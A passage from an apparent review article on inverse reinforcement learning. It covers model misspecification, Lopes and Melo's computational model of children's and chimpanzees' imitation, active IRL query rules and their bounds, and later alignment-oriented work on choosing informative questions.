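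A larger mismatch is that the robot evaluates a person's choices with a model of what its own hand can do. A person could clear a small ball by picking it up, but in Baltazar's model grasping a small ball never clears it. To explain a person's grasp, the robot would need some other reward, perhaps one for keeping the ball on the table. The sorting game avoids this problem because its rules suit the robot's abilities. More generally, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) cites theoretical work by Xu and Liu showing that a wrong model of the expert's dynamics can make the inferred policy systematically worse than the expert's.

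Even if its original model was correct, a robot that gets a new hand may not be able to keep its old reward and replace only the transition model. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that demonstrations in one environment reveal only the parts of the reward that affect behaviour there. For instance, if a hand never drops a box, demonstrations with that hand can't show how bad dropping one is, but a robot with a weaker grip has to weigh that risk. The paper cites results showing that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can remove this ambiguity.

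Missing observations can also distort the inferred reward. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Doctors prescribe treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest, but the records omit blood pressure. Ordinary IRL might then infer that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes, even though all of them were right. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) reports a related effect for rewards learned from people's comparisons instead of demonstrations. In a simulated problem with 20 states, larger errors in the learner's estimate of the situation tended to make the reward harder to recover, though more human feedback helped.

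### Wrong models of the demonstrator

The formula with η is a crude model of the demonstrator, in which mistakes are random except that worse ones are less likely. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticises this assumption when rewards are learned from people's choices between the outputs of AI models, because human errors often come from systematic biases. The same objection applies to a demonstrator who always neglects the same part of a task.

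Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) study such neglect in *Robots That Know What to Ask*. A person shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table, but concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot infer whether the distance is unimportant or the person was too busy to control it, so it may later carry the coffee too close to the laptop. Merker and colleagues replace the single confidence parameter with one for each feature of the task. The demonstrations alone still cannot show which explanation is right, so their robot asks for new ones that focus on the neglected feature. In simulation and in a user study with a real arm, these requests recovered the reward better than random ones.

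*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites results showing that a learner cannot infer both the demonstrator's habits and the reward from behaviour alone by preferring the simplest joint explanation. It also cites experiments in which a wrong model of the demonstrator led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a better model reduced them.

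How much such errors matter depends on what the learner is for. Skalse and Abate note that a reward that differs from the demonstrator's real intentions can be good enough for imitation, provided it leads to good behaviour, but not for discovering those intentions. Lopes and colleagues scored Baltazar's policies, so their results are evidence that the robot imitated successfully, but only indirect evidence that it inferred the goal correctly.

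## Later work: children's imitation and robots that ask

Baltazar learned from whatever a person showed it, and it judged the person's choices by what its own hand could do. Lopes and Melo relaxed both limits in 2009. With two colleagues, they built a model of how children and chimpanzees learn from others, in which the demonstrator and learner can have different options. With Montesano, they developed active inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which the learner chooses what to ask.

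### Three preferences in one learner

Lopes, Melo and colleagues, in *A computational model of social-learning mechanisms*, set out to explain why children sometimes copy an action exactly and sometimes only reproduce its result. Their simulated learner scores each available action in three ways. The baseline score QB favours saving effort, so doing nothing ranks highest. The end-state score QE favours reaching the final state of the demonstration quickly. The intention score QI favours actions that serve the demonstrator's most probable goal, which the learner infers by Bayesian IRL, as Baltazar did. The learner then takes the action with the highest weighted sum:

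Q = λB QB + λE QE + λI QI

The three weights add up to 1. A learner ignores the demonstration if all the weight is on QB, emulates if it is all on QE, and acts on the inferred goal if it is all on QI.

Baltazar's reward function depended only on the state, so it could not favour one of two equally reliable ways of clearing a ball. In the new model, a goal can also include how the demonstrator reaches a state. Suppose actions A and B both lead from state X to state Y, and the demonstrator chooses A. Both actions get the same end-state score, but the intention score is 1 for A and 0 for B, because a demonstrator who only wanted to reach Y could just as well have used B.

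### The forehead and the lamp

In 1988 the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff showed 14-month-olds a box with a panel that lit up when he touched it with his forehead. A week later, most of them used their foreheads too. Gergely and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2002 and added a condition in which the demonstrator held a blanket around herself and could not use her hands. In that condition, 21% of the infants used their foreheads, compared with 69% when her hands were free.

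Lopes and colleagues represent the blanket only by deleting "hand" from the demonstrator's options while she is holding it. When her hands are free, she can light the panel with either "head" or "hand". The infant can use either action in both conditions.

The deletion changes what the infant can infer. The demonstrator's goal might be "light the panel" or "light the panel with the head". If her hands are free, she might use her head half the time with the first goal and nearly always with the second, so seeing her use it favours the second goal by about two to one. If she can only use her head, she would use it with either goal, so seeing her do so is no evidence for one over the other.

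The table below gives an example with invented scores and weights of 0.2 for effort, 0.4 for the end state and 0.4 for the intention.

| Infant's action | Effort score | End-state score | Intention score, hands free | Total, hands free | Intention score, hands occupied | Total, hands occupied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Hand | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
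| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

With these numbers the infant copies the head when the demonstrator's hands were free, and otherwise uses the easier hand.

In the published simulation, Lopes and colleagues held the effort weight at 0.2, raised the intention weight from 0 to 0.8, and ran the model 1,000 times per condition. The runs differed because the program ranked equally likely goals at random. Whenever the intention weight was above zero, the learner copied the head action more often in the hands-free condition. The model reproduces the direction of the difference without special tuning, but nobody fitted it to the figures of 69% and 21%.

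Gergely and colleagues had suggested that infants may think the head has some advantage for turning on the light. The simulated learner is not given any such belief. It does not need the goal of turning on the light either, since the goal of touching the panel with the head would be enough. Infants may still reason about the head's advantage, but the experiment does not require that reasoning.

### Two boxes

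In 2005 Horner and Whiten showed children and chimpanzees how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstrator put a stick into a hole in the top and then into a hole in the front. Only the second step was necessary, which the learner could see if the box was transparent but not if it was opaque. Children aged three and four tended to copy both steps with either box. Chimpanzees mostly skipped the first step when the box was transparent.

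Here Lopes and colleagues varied the learner's knowledge instead of the demonstrator's options. With the opaque box, the simulated learner does not know that it can go straight to the front hole, so it copies both steps whatever its weights. With the transparent box, going straight to the front gets a higher end-state score, but copying both steps gets a higher intention score because the demonstrator took the longer route when a shorter one was available. The learner therefore copies the useless step more often as the intention weight rises, matching the chimpanzees at a low weight and the children at a high one.

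This account of the species difference is weaker than the account of the lamp. Lopes and colleagues set the weights by hand, offer no method for choosing them, and do not explain why children should care more about intentions. Some independent evidence suggests that such preferences shift with circumstances. For example, other researchers found that three- to five-year-olds copied fewer useless steps when a task was urgent. But unless someone measures the weights separately, giving children a high value mainly restates the observation that they copy more.

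The model makes a testable prediction. When Lopes and colleagues set the end-state weight to zero and gradually raised the intention weight in the lamp task, the learner first did nothing, then used its hand, and finally used its head. The middle stage looks like emulation, although the learner gives no separate weight to the end state. They suggest looking for the same sequence in children by giving them a dull task and varying how engaging the demonstrator is.

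### Asking instead of watching

The demonstrations in Baltazar's sorting game covered nearly every arrangement of objects. Lopes and colleagues point out in their paper on active IRL that this is impractical in problems with more than a few dozen states. A demonstrator who does not know what the learner is unsure about will also waste effort on states where the learner could already have worked out the answer. In active IRL, the learner begins with a small demonstration and then repeats four steps:

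1. Sample many reward functions from the posterior, given the demonstration so far.
2. Compute the policy that each sampled reward implies.
3. Measure how much these policies disagree in each state.
4. Ask the demonstrator what to do in the state with the most disagreement, and add the answer to the demonstration.

The measure of disagreement is entropy, which is zero when all the policies agree and grows as they spread out. For each action in a state, the learner takes the probability that each sampled policy gives to that action and sorts these probabilities into K equal intervals between 0 and 1. If μ(k) is the share of policies in interval k, the entropy for that action is

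H = −Σ μ(k) log μ(k)

The state's score is the average of H over all actions. Suppose a robot that can grasp, tap or touch has sampled ten rewards. In one state, the robot would tap under all ten resulting policies, so the score is 0. In another, it would tap under five and touch under five. With logarithms to base 2, H is 1 for the tap, 1 for the touch and 0 for the grasp. The score is therefore 0.67, and the robot asks about this state because its score is higher.

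The demonstrator's answers can only settle uncertainty about actions, so the states where the reward is most uncertain are not always the best places to ask. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, and some uncertainty about the reward would remain even if the learner knew the right action everywhere. If a state allows only one action, for instance, the learner may know little about the reward and still gain nothing by asking what to do there.

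### When asking helps

Lopes and colleagues tested the method in simulation. Their simplest problem was a line of 21 positions from −1 to 1, on which the learner could move left or right. The reward peaked at 0.15, and the learner was given only the information that the reward followed a quadratic curve. The initial demonstration gave the correct action at the three positions nearest each end but did not cover the other 15. The learner asked about 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, in that order. The answers (right, left, right, left) placed the peak between 0.1 and 0.2, which gave the learner the best policy for the whole line. This sequence was close to bisection, in which each question cuts the remaining range roughly in half.

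In a second problem, the learner had to find a goal and a puddle to avoid in a square area. It could ask about ten states at a time, and its questions concentrated around the goal and the puddle.

Two further tests compared active questions with random ones, averaging over 50 trials. On a 15 × 15 grid where only the position of the goal was unknown, active learning reached the same error as random questions with about a third of the samples. On a 10 × 10 grid where every cell had its own independent reward, it had no apparent advantage.

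The difference depends on how much the learner can infer about other states from one answer. If there is a single goal, learning that the best move in one cell is north rules out many positions for the goal, which settles the best move in many other cells. If each cell's reward is independent, almost any policy is possible, and the learner has to ask about nearly every cell. Baltazar's reward function was also unrestricted, with 17 separate numbers, so choosing its own questions might have helped little in the sorting game. It would probably have gained more from a simpler description of the task, such as one value for each kind of object.

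Active IRL also takes a lot of computation. In a problem with 100 states, full sampling required about 12,000 reward functions, and the learner had to compute the best policy for each. Lopes and colleagues therefore used a shortcut in the grid tests. The learner first found a reward that fit the data well and then sampled only near it, which reduced the number of policies to about 70. The shortcut can fail when very different rewards explain the answers equally well, because the learner then explores only one of them.

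### A bound on the number of questions

Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved how many questions a modified version of the method needs. The learner starts with a finite list of candidate rewards, each of which predicts the best action in every state. It usually asks about the state where the candidates, weighted by their current probabilities, give the least decisive prediction. Each answer shifts probability towards the candidates that predicted it. If the list has N candidates, the learner picks the right one with probability above 1 − δ once the number of questions t satisfies

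t ≥ (1/λ) log(N/δ)

Here λ is a rate of progress, unrelated to the weights in the social-learning model. It depends on how noisy the answers are and how well the available questions separate the candidates. Because of the logarithm, a longer list of candidates requires few extra questions. For example, with two actions, a demonstrator who errs 10% of the time, a learner that assumes a 20% error rate, and questions that separate the candidates well, λ is about 0.094. Then 99 questions are enough to find the right reward among 500 with 95% probability, and doubling the list adds only seven or eight questions.

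The proof requires each candidate to have a single best action in every state. It also requires that the learner can get from any state to any other in steps, with only one candidate changing its prediction at each step. A list of candidates that can produce every possible policy violates the second condition. The logarithm of such a list's length also grows in proportion to the number of states, which fits the lack of gain on the 10 × 10 grid in 2009.

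In simulation, the learner needed far fewer questions than my example's bound would suggest.

With 500 candidate rewards, the learner identified the right one after about 10 answers in a driving game with 16,875 states, and after about 20 in a maze with 900. Halving a list of 500 nine times leaves a single candidate, so 10 answers is close to ideal. However, the true reward was always on the list, which could not be guaranteed for a real robot. The theorem also does not strictly cover these tests, because some states had several best actions and the learner was given the exact error rate, while the proof requires an overestimate.

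### From robot teaching to alignment

Research on AI alignment aims to make AI systems act on what people want. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024) credit the 2009 paper with introducing active learning into IRL and connect the approach to Stuart Russell's three principles for beneficial AI: a machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Bayesian IRL is one way to put these principles into practice. The prior over rewards expresses the initial uncertainty, and the demonstrations are the behaviour. Having the machine choose its questions saves people's time and can cover risky situations that rarely come up in ordinary demonstrations.

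Bajgar and colleagues ask for whole trajectories (sequences of states and actions) instead of single actions, because a person teaching a car would rather drive for a while than label isolated moments. The learner chooses the starting state with the highest expected information gain:

EIG = average of [log p(τ | r) − log p(τ)]

Here τ is a trajectory that an expert with reward r might produce, and p(τ) is its probability averaged over the rewards the learner still considers possible. The gain is high when different rewards would lead to clearly different trajectories.

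They tested this on a 6 × 6 grid with unknown penalties for mud, water and lava, and on a 7 × 7 grid with random rewards. On both, the method left less uncertainty about the reward and produced better policies than choosing starting states at random. On the random grid, the learner gained more from a trajectory than from one answer about a single state, but less than from the same number of separately chosen answers. Which is better depends on which takes the person more effort.

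### Questions that teach nothing

The 6 × 6 grid included a "jail" that the agent could never leave. Under a rule published by Kweon and colleagues in 2023, the learner requests demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. Every action in the jail has the same result, so the expert acts at random there and its actions are as hard to predict as possible. The learner therefore chose the jail every time and learned nothing. Choosing by expected information gain avoids this problem because the expert would act at random in the jail whatever the reward, so the gain there is zero.

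Bajgar and colleagues attribute the same weakness to the 2009 rule, but its formula does not support this. The rule measures how much the sampled policies disagree with each other, not how random each one is. If every sampled policy gives all actions in the jail equal probability, the policies agree and the score is zero.

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) make a better objection in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They describe two states with two actions each. In the first state, one action is worth either 5 or 7 and the other is worth 1, so the learner already knows which is better. In the second, each action is worth 2 or 3, so the learner does not know which is better. They calculate an entropy of 1.0 for the first state and 0.86 for the second, so under the rule the learner asks about the first state, where the answer cannot help it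 choose.

With their numbers, the example works only if the learner distinguishes a probability of 0.9997 from one of 0.99999. The 2009 rule sorts probabilities into intervals, and these two fall into the same interval unless the rule uses about 3,000 of them. The objection still holds for a less reliable expert. If the confidence parameter is 0.2 instead of 2, the rule chooses the wrong question even with only ten intervals.

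Bajgar and colleagues propose that the learner ask where an answer would reveal most about whether its current action is a serious mistake. On an 8 × 8 grid, this produced better policies than the 2009 rule, although an earlier method by Brown and colleagues did about as well. They also prove a limit on the expected number of demonstrations and present it as the first guarantee of its kind for active IRL with noisy experts. They do not cite Melo and Lopes, whose bound also allows for noise. That bound limits the chance of choosing the wrong candidate from a list, while the newer guarantee limits how much worse than optimal the learned policy is likely to be.

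### Successors and relatives

Villin and colleagues, who also cite the 2009 paper, let the learner choose the environment in which the expert acts. The learner first tries each available environment in turn, then picks the one likely to reveal most about the reward. In a test with 100 random mazes, a version without the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as a learner that cycled through the mazes did with 100. This version often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random. Unlike the random behaviour in the jail, this gives the learner new information, because it shows that none of the cells within reach is better than the others.

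Other recent work shares the idea of choosing what to ask, but this similarity alone does not show that it derives from the 2009 paper. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) picks start and goal points so that the resulting demonstrations reveal unknown constraints. *LOPAL* (2026) directs new demonstrations to places where good ones are missing.

The same caution applies to learning rewards from human preferences, where a person compares two behaviours instead of demonstrating one. Active questioning is established there too, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies it to underspecified rewards. Bajgar and colleagues treat preference comparisons as an alternative to active IRL, not an outgrowth of it. They note that a comparison generally provides less information than a demonstration but is useful when people find it hard to demonstrate a task well.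 Melo and Lopes addressed the same difficulty in 2013 by letting the teacher state rewards directly. For example, someone who cannot find the way through a maze can still reward a robot for getting out.
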